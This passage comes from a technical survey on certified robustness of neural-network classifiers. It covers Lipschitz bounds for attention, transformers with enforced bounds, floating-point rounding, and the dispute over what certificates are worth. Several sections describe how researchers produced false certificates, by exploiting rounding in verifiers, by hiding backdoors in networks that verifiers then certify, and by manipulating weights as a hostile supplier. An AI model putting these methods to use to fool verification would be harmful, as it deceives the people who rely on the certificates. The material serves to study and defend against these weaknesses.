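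Adversarially trained networks overfit, whereas the certified networks of Huster and colleagues could not even fit their training images. More data helps with overfitting, but a lot is needed. Brau and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues that used 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to reach 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, without certificates. The study's trend shows robust accuracy leveling off at about 90%, and getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many.

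### Ambiguous labels

If the same input can occur with different labels, no classifier can be right every time. The lowest possible error rate is the Bayes error, and it rises when an attacker can alter the inputs.

Suppose an input is a single number drawn from one of two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, one with mean 1 and the other with mean −1. The best classifier uses the sign of the input and is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input by 0.5 can shift the means to 0.5 and −0.5, and then no classifier can be right more than 84.1% of the time. With a shift of 1, the two classes coincide and the limit drops to 50%. These limits apply to every certificate because certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy.

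The known limits of this kind are weak for the standard image datasets. Among SVHN's 73,257 training images, one appears twice with different labels, so any classifier must get at least one of the copies wrong. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that estimated the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets and found it to be zero at the usual attack sizes. But these datasets contain few ambiguous images, and an estimate from a finite sample can miss overlap between classes. Mangal and colleagues accept that a trade-off is unavoidable where classes overlap, but they question whether robustness is desirable there, since a nearby input may correctly have another label.

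### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

A certificate can be useful in one norm and vacuous in another. Converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, but converting it to ℓ1 leaves it unchanged, because the ℓ2 norm of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. Similarly, an ℓ∞ radius is also a valid ℓ2 radius of the same size, because the ℓ∞ norm never exceeds the ℓ2 norm.

The table converts three ℓ2 radii into the number of brightness steps, out of 255, by which every value in the image may change at once.

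| ℓ2 radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 108/255 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 0.66 |

In an ordinary image file, brightness changes in whole steps, so an ℓ∞ radius below one step covers no altered image. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 photograph is far larger than most deterministic certificates for ImageNet, but it implies an ℓ∞ radius below one step and so is vacuous as an ℓ∞ guarantee. As an ℓ2 guarantee, it covers a one-step change in any 65,025 of the 150,528 colour values. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 can change every value by about eight steps, which is more than the table's largest radius covers.

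The loss from converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing by $\sqrt d$ depends on the classifier. If a linear classifier weights all coordinates equally, its true ℓ∞ radius is $1/\sqrt d$ of its ℓ2 radius, so the conversion loses nothing. If it uses only one coordinate, the two radii are equal, and the conversion makes the ℓ∞ guarantee 388 times too small for a 224 × 224 colour image. Only a certificate derived directly in ℓ∞ can avoid that loss.

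### Dot-product attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant if their inputs can be arbitrarily large. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors called tokens. It compares each token with the others using dot products, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs weighted averages of the tokens.

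Take three tokens that are single numbers, $x$, $t$ and $-t$, and set all the layer's learned matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

$$\frac{x\,e^{x^2}+t\,e^{xt}-t\,e^{-xt}}{e^{x^2}+e^{xt}+e^{-xt}} .$$

At $x=0$ the three weights are equal and the output is zero. A small change in $x$ shifts weight from one distant token to the other, and the output's slope is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds the slope for every input.

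Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, which gives distant tokens almost no weight. In the example with $t=10$, the slope at $x=0$ falls from 67 to about 1. They proved an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of this attention, but Brau and colleagues point out that the bound gets worse as sequences get longer.

Limiting the size of the tokens also makes the constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the local constant of ordinary attention is then at most $C\sqrt n$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens, where $C$ depends on the layer's weights and the size limit. On real text in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the measured constant grew only like $n^{1/4}$. But it grew like $\sqrt n$ on inputs constructed to be as bad as possible, so a certificate that must cover all inputs cannot use the slower rate.

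### Transformers with an enforced bound

A finite constant for each layer still leaves the product over the layers. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with modified attention and residual connections, and without the usual normalization layers, while keeping every weight matrix within a fixed norm. Their main tool was Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm. At each step, weight decay multiplies the norm $w$ of a matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$, and the update adds at most the learning rate $\eta$. The norm can therefore grow only until

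$$w=w(1-\lambda\eta)+\eta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w=1/\lambda .$$

The more common optimizer AdamW has no such limit on its updates, and in 2,400 training runs on small networks it gave worse combinations of accuracy and Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues also introduced the spectral soft cap, which shrinks large singular values and hardly changes small ones. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma'=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then replaces $\sigma'$ with $\sigma'+\alpha(\sigma')^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a value of 1 becomes 0.973, while a value of 0.1 changes by less than a millionth.

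The table gives the share of tokens that the transformers predicted correctly.

| Parameters | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million | Internet | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million | Internet | $10^{264}$ | 39.4% |
| 145 million, ordinary training | Internet | none | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary transformer required raising the bound from below 10 to $10^{264}$. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be on the order of $10^{-263}$, which is vacuous.

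The transformer with the bound of $10^{264}$ is probably far less steep than that. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. They computed the bound by multiplying and adding the constants of the components, and they note that tighter methods exist. But even a reduction by a factor of $10^{100}$ would leave a bound of $10^{164}$. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

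## 2020 to 2026: Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

The proofs behind the certificates described so far assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Most networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Float64 keeps 53 binary digits and float16 only 11. Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. It changes the network's scores, so the program that runs differs slightly from the function in the proof, and it changes the values the certifier computes, such as a Lipschitz constant or a radius.

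### False certificates from rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates from MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. A complete verifier is easy to exploit because it certifies distances up to the minimal perturbation, leaving no margin for numerical error.

They darkened a test image until the verifier could barely prove that its label was stable within a given ℓ∞ distance. They then used the verifier to find the image within that distance where the top label's score exceeded the next by the least, and made random pixel changes of up to 0.0000002 until the network, computed with rounding, gave a different label. This worked because rounding errors are erratic. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth made the scores jump irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.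 Different programs for the same convolution also produced different rounding errors, so each program needed its own adversarial images.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who also designs the network. They built networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the label, and exploited rounding in the verifier to make it declare those networks robust.

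Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked ordinary classifiers at unaltered test images. A linear classifier's certified radius is exact, so if rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, an adversarial example can lie inside it. The researchers moved the input by the computed radius towards the decision boundary and tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors. On random linear classifiers, about half the attacks succeeded when they computed the length of the change with ordinary rounding, and about 5% succeeded when they used a guaranteed upper bound on that length. On linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23% and 0.16% respectively.

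Each neural-network test ran a verifier at the distance of a known adversarial example, where a sound verifier must not issue a certificate. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such distances on a tiny network, and a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on a network with 100 hidden neurons. The tests used rounded lengths. Because every radius was set at a known adversarial example, the rates do not show how often ordinary certificates are false.

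The error in a radius depends on the classifier and the input, so subtracting a small constant from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic and reporting its lower bound. Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower bound, which is rounded down, and an upper bound, which is rounded up. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

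### Power iteration and Gram iteration

A Lipschitz certificate can be wrong even without rounding error. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it too early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration instead, a method from 2023 that approaches the norm from above. It starts with the matrix $M_0=M$ and repeatedly computes

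$$M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i .$$

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after $n$ steps

$$\|M\|\ \le\ \|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}.$$

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

The diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has spectral norm 2. Starting from (1, 1), the power method produces the vectors (4, 1), (16, 1) and (64, 1), and its estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector. Gram iteration produces matrices with diagonals (4, 1), (16, 1) and (256, 1). The table also gives the certified radius for a margin of 2, which should be 1 if the lead's slope is at most the spectral norm.

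| Steps | Power estimate | Radius | Gram bound | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 1.265 | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 1.023 | 2.031 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 1.0015 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 1.0001 | 2.000002 | 0.999999 |

Every radius in the power column is too large, and every radius in the Gram column is valid. A poor starting vector makes the power method's error much larger. Its first two estimates from (0.001, 1) are 1.000001 and 1.00002, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001 would return about 1 and certify twice the correct radius.

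Gram iteration takes more computation than the power method because each step multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. Its matrix entries also grow very quickly, so Tobler and colleagues rescale the matrix at every step and cut its entries to 16 decimal places. They then bound the effect of the discarded digits and add that bound to the result, so that it remains an upper bound.

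### The flaws in GloRo's code

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, the 2021 method that trains a network together with its certificate. The most serious was an error in rescaling vectors during power iteration, which made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small for layers with small weights.

To exploit it, they trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the network's scores and true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged, but the code now reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, far above the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues had reported for GloRo at this radius. Attacks within the radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images can be robust at that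 radius.

The code also certified, at any radius, any input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary. Someone who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Finally, rounding could reduce the Lipschitz constants of a network with very small weights to 0.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies a score vector at a given radius, then for any input with those scores, the classifier assigns the same label to every point within that radius. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The program computes with exact fractions to avoid rounding.

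On networks trained normally with GloRo, the new certifier's certified robust accuracy was within 0.22 percentage points of that of GloRo's code on all three datasets tested. The flaws therefore made little difference to these networks, and the main danger is that somebody manipulates the weights. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the new certifier certified 95.74% of images, 1.72 points below the share that withstood several attacks.

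### Why a rounded network is not a Lipschitz function

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), Murray drops this assumption and bounds the network's rounding error as well.

A program that adds 1,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 1,000,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic, because its output equals its input. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so in float32 the program rounds its input to the nearest sixteenth. The input 0.03125 gives 0, and the next float32 number, about 0.000000004 higher, gives 0.0625, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input.

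Rounding can change a network's scores by an amount that does not shrink as two inputs get closer, so a larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for this error. Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, that computers only compute step functions, also applies here.

### Counterexamples with ordinary and manipulated weights

A Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the true distance to the decision boundary, and the gap might be large enough to offset rounding errors. Murray tested this on the three float32 networks from the Dafny study, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

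The first search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and bisected the line back towards the image. It found points that the Dafny certifier certified even though the float32 network gave a different label to another point within the certified radius. Murray collected 30 of these false certificates for each network and checked them in exact arithmetic. Their radii ranged from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. The radii were larger in the less precise float16, reaching 0.009, and smaller in the more precise float64, between $10^{-16}$ and $5\times10^{-15}$.

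Murray then searched for false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), requiring both the certified image and the altered one to be ordinary images with whole brightness steps. The search was not exhaustive, but it found none, which suggests that rounding rarely matters when the weights come from normal training.

The result changes if a hostile supplier chooses the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this hardly affects the scores and leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged. In float32, the large numbers produce large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation, as in the example above. The errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

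| Dataset | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss adversarial examples. A buyer who checked the accuracy and the certificates would have no reason to suspect these networks.

### A separate bound for rounding

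Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the exact network's lead and adds a separate limit on rounding. Let $g$ be the winner's exact lead over a rival and $\hat g$ the lead in floating point. Suppose rounding changes the lead by at most $E_0$ at the input $x$ and by at most $E_\varepsilon$ anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. For every $x'$ in that ball,

$$\hat g(x')\ \ge\ g(x')-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ g(x)-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat g(x)-E_0-L\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon .$$

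If the last expression is positive for every rival, the label is stable in floating point too. For example, with a computed lead of 2, $L\varepsilon=1.5$ and rounding limits of 0.1 and 0.15, a lead of at least 0.25 remains. The rounding limit must cover the whole ball because the error at $x'$ may be larger than the error at $x$.

Murray computes the limits layer by layer. Let $D_\ell$ bound how far rounding can move the output of layer $\ell$. Without the small terms for biases and extremely small numbers, the rule for a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs is approximately

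$$D_\ell\ \approx\ \|W_\ell\|\,D_{\ell-1}+(n+1)\,u\,\big\|\,|W_\ell|\,\big\|\,r_{\ell-1}.$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, amplified by this layer. The second is the rounding error that the layer adds, where $r_{\ell-1}$ bounds the length of its input and $u$ is the relative error of one operation, $2^{-24}$ in float32. The second term uses $|W_\ell|$, the matrix of absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors can remain even where positive and negative products cancel. The rule holds for any order of addition provided no number overflows, so the certifier also checks for overflow at every layer.

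For a layer with 784 inputs, the factor $(n+1)u$ is about 0.00005 in float32. In float16, the exact version of this factor is about 0.47, so the possible error is nearly half as large as the numbers. The hostile networks have very large values of $r$, so their rounding limits are also very large. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for them at the usual radii, and it rejected all the false certificates found earlier.

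The layer rule assumes the worst case at every step. Before releasing a network, its developers can run it in float64 as well, measure the actual lengths and errors at $x$, and add a proven allowance for the rest of the ball. This gives smaller limits that are still sound.

Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and tracks its rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this takes 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions.

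### The cost in certified accuracy

The table gives Murray's certified robust accuracies for float32 networks, in percent. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, here in 62 or 47 classes. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example.

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding limits | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
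| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The loss is below four points except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 loss to the length of the input relative to the certified radius, a ratio of about 207, compared with about 35 for the 62-class EMNIST task. Rounding limits grow with the input's length. The architecture is not the cause, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

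In float64, the limits are so small that the certifier loses no certificates. In float16, it certifies nothing.

Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier found to handle floating-point rounding on networks of this size. ERAN bounds the network neuron by neuron. It works with ℓ∞ changes, so Murray divided each ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt d$, which gave ERAN a smaller region to verify. ERAN's float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image tasks, so Murray also ran a version modified to underestimate rounding error.

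| Dataset | Murray, float64 measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, modified | ERAN, float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN does better than the Lipschitz method when both assume exact arithmetic, but it loses more than 90% of its certified accuracy once it accounts for rounding. ERAN adds a rounding allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

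The comparison favours Murray's method partly because the networks were trained to have small global Lipschitz bounds. It does not show how the two methods would compare on networks trained for ERAN.

### What remains unverified

Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program, checked only by tests and inspection. On the three image networks, the certifier's exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the Dafny certifier. Murray used generative AI to develop both the Rocq proofs and the Python code. Rocq checks every step of a proof, but a person still has to judge whether the theorems describe the intended network.

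The certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks. Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions and, with extra error terms, to residual connections and smooth activations. Real software can depart from the assumed arithmetic. For example, TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero. Murray derives larger error terms for this case, but without a machine-checked proof, and leaves specialized processor routines to future work. The exact routine matters for security because a 2025 attack that Murray cites uses the order of addition or the precision to trigger a backdoor.

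Very large networks are even harder to certify when rounding is taken into account. Murray's largest network has about four million weights, while LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. On HIGGS, widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons increased the loss of certificates to rounding from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although float64 measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

Large models train faster in low precision, but low precision makes certification harder. Murray's certifier rejects any network with a layer where $nu$ is 1 or more, and in float16 $nu$ is 2 for a layer with LipNeXt's 4,096 channels. Many processors multiply in float16 and add in float32, which is more accurate, but Murray has not yet modelled this.

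Rounding the weights also affects the Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt's constant of 1 relies on orthogonal matrices, and a rounded matrix is generally only close to orthogonal. As with the Parseval penalty, norms slightly above 1 can multiply across the layers, so a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 may be unsound. A sound certificate for such a network would need a proven upper bound on the norm of every stored matrix and a bound on the rounding error of the processor that runs it.

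## From 2023: The dispute over what a certificate is worth

Even a certificate free of rounding errors and software flaws proves only that a label is stable, and researchers disagree about how useful that is to someone deploying a classifier. Mangal and colleagues defended certification in 2023 but conceded that its practical impact was unclear. Companies were deploying fragile models, and few had adopted certified defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may make it less so.

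### The case for certification

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers may do more than make small ℓp changes, but they treat stability under those changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical work. In their view, a model without this stability also relies on the wrong features. They compare it to a network that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, since in both cases something that should be irrelevant decides the label. They doubt that larger models and datasets will solve the problem, because attackers construct inputs that hardly ever occur in natural data.

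A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which would end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. Mangal and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole classifier. If attackers can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$, and the true label never changes within $\varepsilon$ of a natural input, then the certified robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any such attack.

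They also list side benefits that other researchers have linked to ℓp robustness, such as better detection of unfamiliar inputs, easier transfer to new tasks and more interpretable predictions. In machines that steer by camera, more accurate vision models allow stronger safety proofs for the whole system, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are stable. These are arguments for robust training, but a network can have the benefits without certificates.

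### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues call their main objection the paradox of "detection without distinction". A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. If an attacker has already altered the input, the certificate may be a bound on the altered input's distance from its correct label. A certificate is therefore no evidence that nobody has tampered with the input. In the extreme case, a spam filter that labels every message "not spam" has an unlimited certified radius for each one.

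Altered inputs may tend to have small radii because they often lie close to the decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support. They also warn that an attacker who sees the radius can skip any smaller change, so they would show certificates only to trusted users. Hiding certificates helps only against attackers who lack the model's weights, since anyone who has a Lipschitz network can compute its certificates.

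Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this objection: if a classifier refuses every input without a certificate at $\varepsilon$, no input it accepts is adversarial. Like the guarantee for Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' detector, the theorem assumes the attacker moved the input by at most $\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose a classifier answers A for negative numbers and B for positive ones. The certified radius is then the distance to zero. Let $\varepsilon=0.3$. An attacker who starts at −0.2 and moves by 0.3 reaches 0.1, where the radius is smaller than $\varepsilon$ and the classifier refuses. An attacker who moves by 0.6 reaches 0.4, where the radius is larger than $\varepsilon$ and the classifier accepts the input with the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label is stable if the attacker stays within $\varepsilon$. Even then, the original label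 may have been wrong.

They also complain that practitioners have no good way to choose a certification scheme. Papers rarely compare methods by memory, running time and how easily the work can be split among processors. Randomized smoothing, for instance, needs many runs, which can be spread over any number of machines, while interval methods may need only one pass but a lot of memory. VNN-COMP, the competition for verifiers, controls for such differences but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods.

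A radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 2 might contain every other input in a dataset or none of them. On MNIST, a radius of 2 rarely reaches more than halfway to an image of another class, according to Huster and colleagues' measurements.

Finally, Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". They compare this to differential privacy, where companies can use a formal guarantee as advertising. Their concern is a prediction about users, and they themselves call for research on how the wording affects people's expectations.

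### Do attackers stay within a small ball?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They wanted, at a minimum, a rough outline of a real system and its likely attackers.

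Small ℓp balls are a poor model of many known attacks. Mangal and colleagues themselves cite eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that cause a vehicle to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Suppose a patch covers 1% of a 224 × 224 colour photograph and changes each colour value there by half its range. The ℓ2 length of this change is about 19, while the largest radius in the ImageNet results for smoothing was 3.5. A slight rotation that a person barely notices can also produce a large ℓ2 change. A certificate in one norm may also give little protection against an attacker who works in another, as the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ showed.

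Mangal and colleagues reply that methods developed for ℓp balls can be extended to other changes. For example, one can certify against rotations by bounding the angle of rotation. They add that nobody can write down a general definition of "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

This is a good reason to study ℓp balls, but it does not show that a certified system is safe from the attackers it will face. The minimum requirement also depends on the system. The ℓp model lets an attacker alter every coordinate, which requires complete control over the input. Attackers who can only put stickers on road signs cannot make some of the changes inside the ball, so a classifier could fail on those changes without being vulnerable to them.

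### When the true label changes inside the radius

A certified radius can also be too large. If a small change turns an image of a 3 into a 5, a classifier that still labels it a 3 is stable but wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained for ℓp robustness were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST classifiers, including one with certificates.

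For each of 100 test images, their program searched images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and used the closest match to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change to any pixel | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
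|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The certified network came from a 2019 study, which proved that its accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87% under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the people's only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-altered images, its label matched theirs 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

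The proof was correct, but the radius was too large for the task. At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can raise black pixels to 0.4 and lower white ones to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same grey.

The result at 0.3 is more troubling for the theorem about certified accuracy, which assumes that the true label is constant within $\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between MNIST classes, and 0.3 is less than half of it, yet people still relabelled about a fifth of the images. The distance between images in a dataset does not determine where the true label changes, because the altered images are not in the dataset. The theorem's assumption therefore fails at 0.3 for many MNIST images, so certified accuracy at that radius is no longer a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

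Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues suspect, for example, that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST's tidy, centred images but would be of little use for handwriting in general. A network that relies on this feature can be both accurate on the test set and stable under large changes.

Robust training made the errors more common. Among the images that people had relabelled after changes of size 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 33%, while one adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. The samples were small, but agreement also fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger changes. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. The altered images lay outside the radius those networks were trained for, so choosing a smaller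 radius avoids false conclusions from the certificate but not this side effect of training. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but not enough to match an undefended network.

On photographs, today's certified radii are mostly too small for this to matter. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. LipNeXt's largest ImageNet radius is 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the problem begins closer to the usual attack sizes. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25 brightness steps reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, where the standard attack uses about eight.

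A better general-purpose distance probably won't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance could be used to label any input by finding its nearest labelled example. This supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that visual similarity has no usable formal definition, but it also means the right radius has to be found separately for each task.

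### What to do with an uncertified input

Mangal and colleagues suggest that a deployed classifier could refuse inputs it cannot certify, as GloRo does, or pass them to a person. The check has to be fast, which they consider a strong argument for Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues call a missing certificate the only reliable, actionable information that certification currently provides, although a certificate may be missing only because the bound is loose.

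Refusing such inputs discards many correct answers. At a radius of 36/255, for example, LipNeXt would refuse 15.8% of all ImageNet photographs even though it classifies them correctly.

An attacker can also cause refusals, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. With a Lipschitz certificate, a change of length $\varepsilon$ can reduce the certified radius by up to $\varepsilon$, so an input needs a radius of at least $2\varepsilon$ before the attack to guarantee a radius of $\varepsilon$ afterwards. On CIFAR-10, doubling the radius from 36/255 to 72/255 lowers the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt network trained without artificial images by 14.4 percentage points. An attacker limited to 36/255 cannot change the labels of the images certified at the smaller radius but not the larger one, but may be able to make the classifier refuse them. Refusal may be acceptable for a medical scan that a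 person can review, but a car cannot wait for someone to review an image of the road.

### Certificates for image segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a segmentation network with a known ℓ2 Lipschitz constant $L$. Each correctly labelled pixel then has a certified radius $R_i$, equal to its margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$.

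Certifying each pixel separately would be too pessimistic, because all the pixels share one attack budget. A change of length $\varepsilon$ moves the whole set of scores by at most $L\varepsilon$, and flipping pixel $i$ uses at least $LR_i$ of that movement. Since squared lengths add up, an attacker can flip a group of pixels only if

$$\sum_i R_i^2\ \le\ \varepsilon^2 .$$

If three pixels each have a certified radius of 0.2 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, separate certificates would allow all three to flip. But flipping two together would require a squared change of at least $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$, more than the budget of $\varepsilon^2=0.0625$, so at most one can flip. For a whole image, one adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until the budget runs out.

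On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 77.34% at 0.17. Randomized smoothing reached 83.13% and 84.84% with another network, but took about a minute per image instead of a tenth of a second. Massena and colleagues tested smoothing on only 100 images because it was slow, and they acknowledge that it does better with enough computation.

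These radii are very small for such large images. Within a radius of 0.17, an attacker can change about 1,900 of the 3.1 million colour values by one brightness step each. The guarantees were also weak in a medical test, where the network outlined polyps in images from inside the bowel. At a radius of 0.1, the proof did not rule out an attack that hid up to 61% of the polyp pixels, and at 0.3 up to 87%.

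### Certificates for text

The ℓp norms do not apply directly to text, because an attacker can insert or delete characters, which changes the length of the input. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another.

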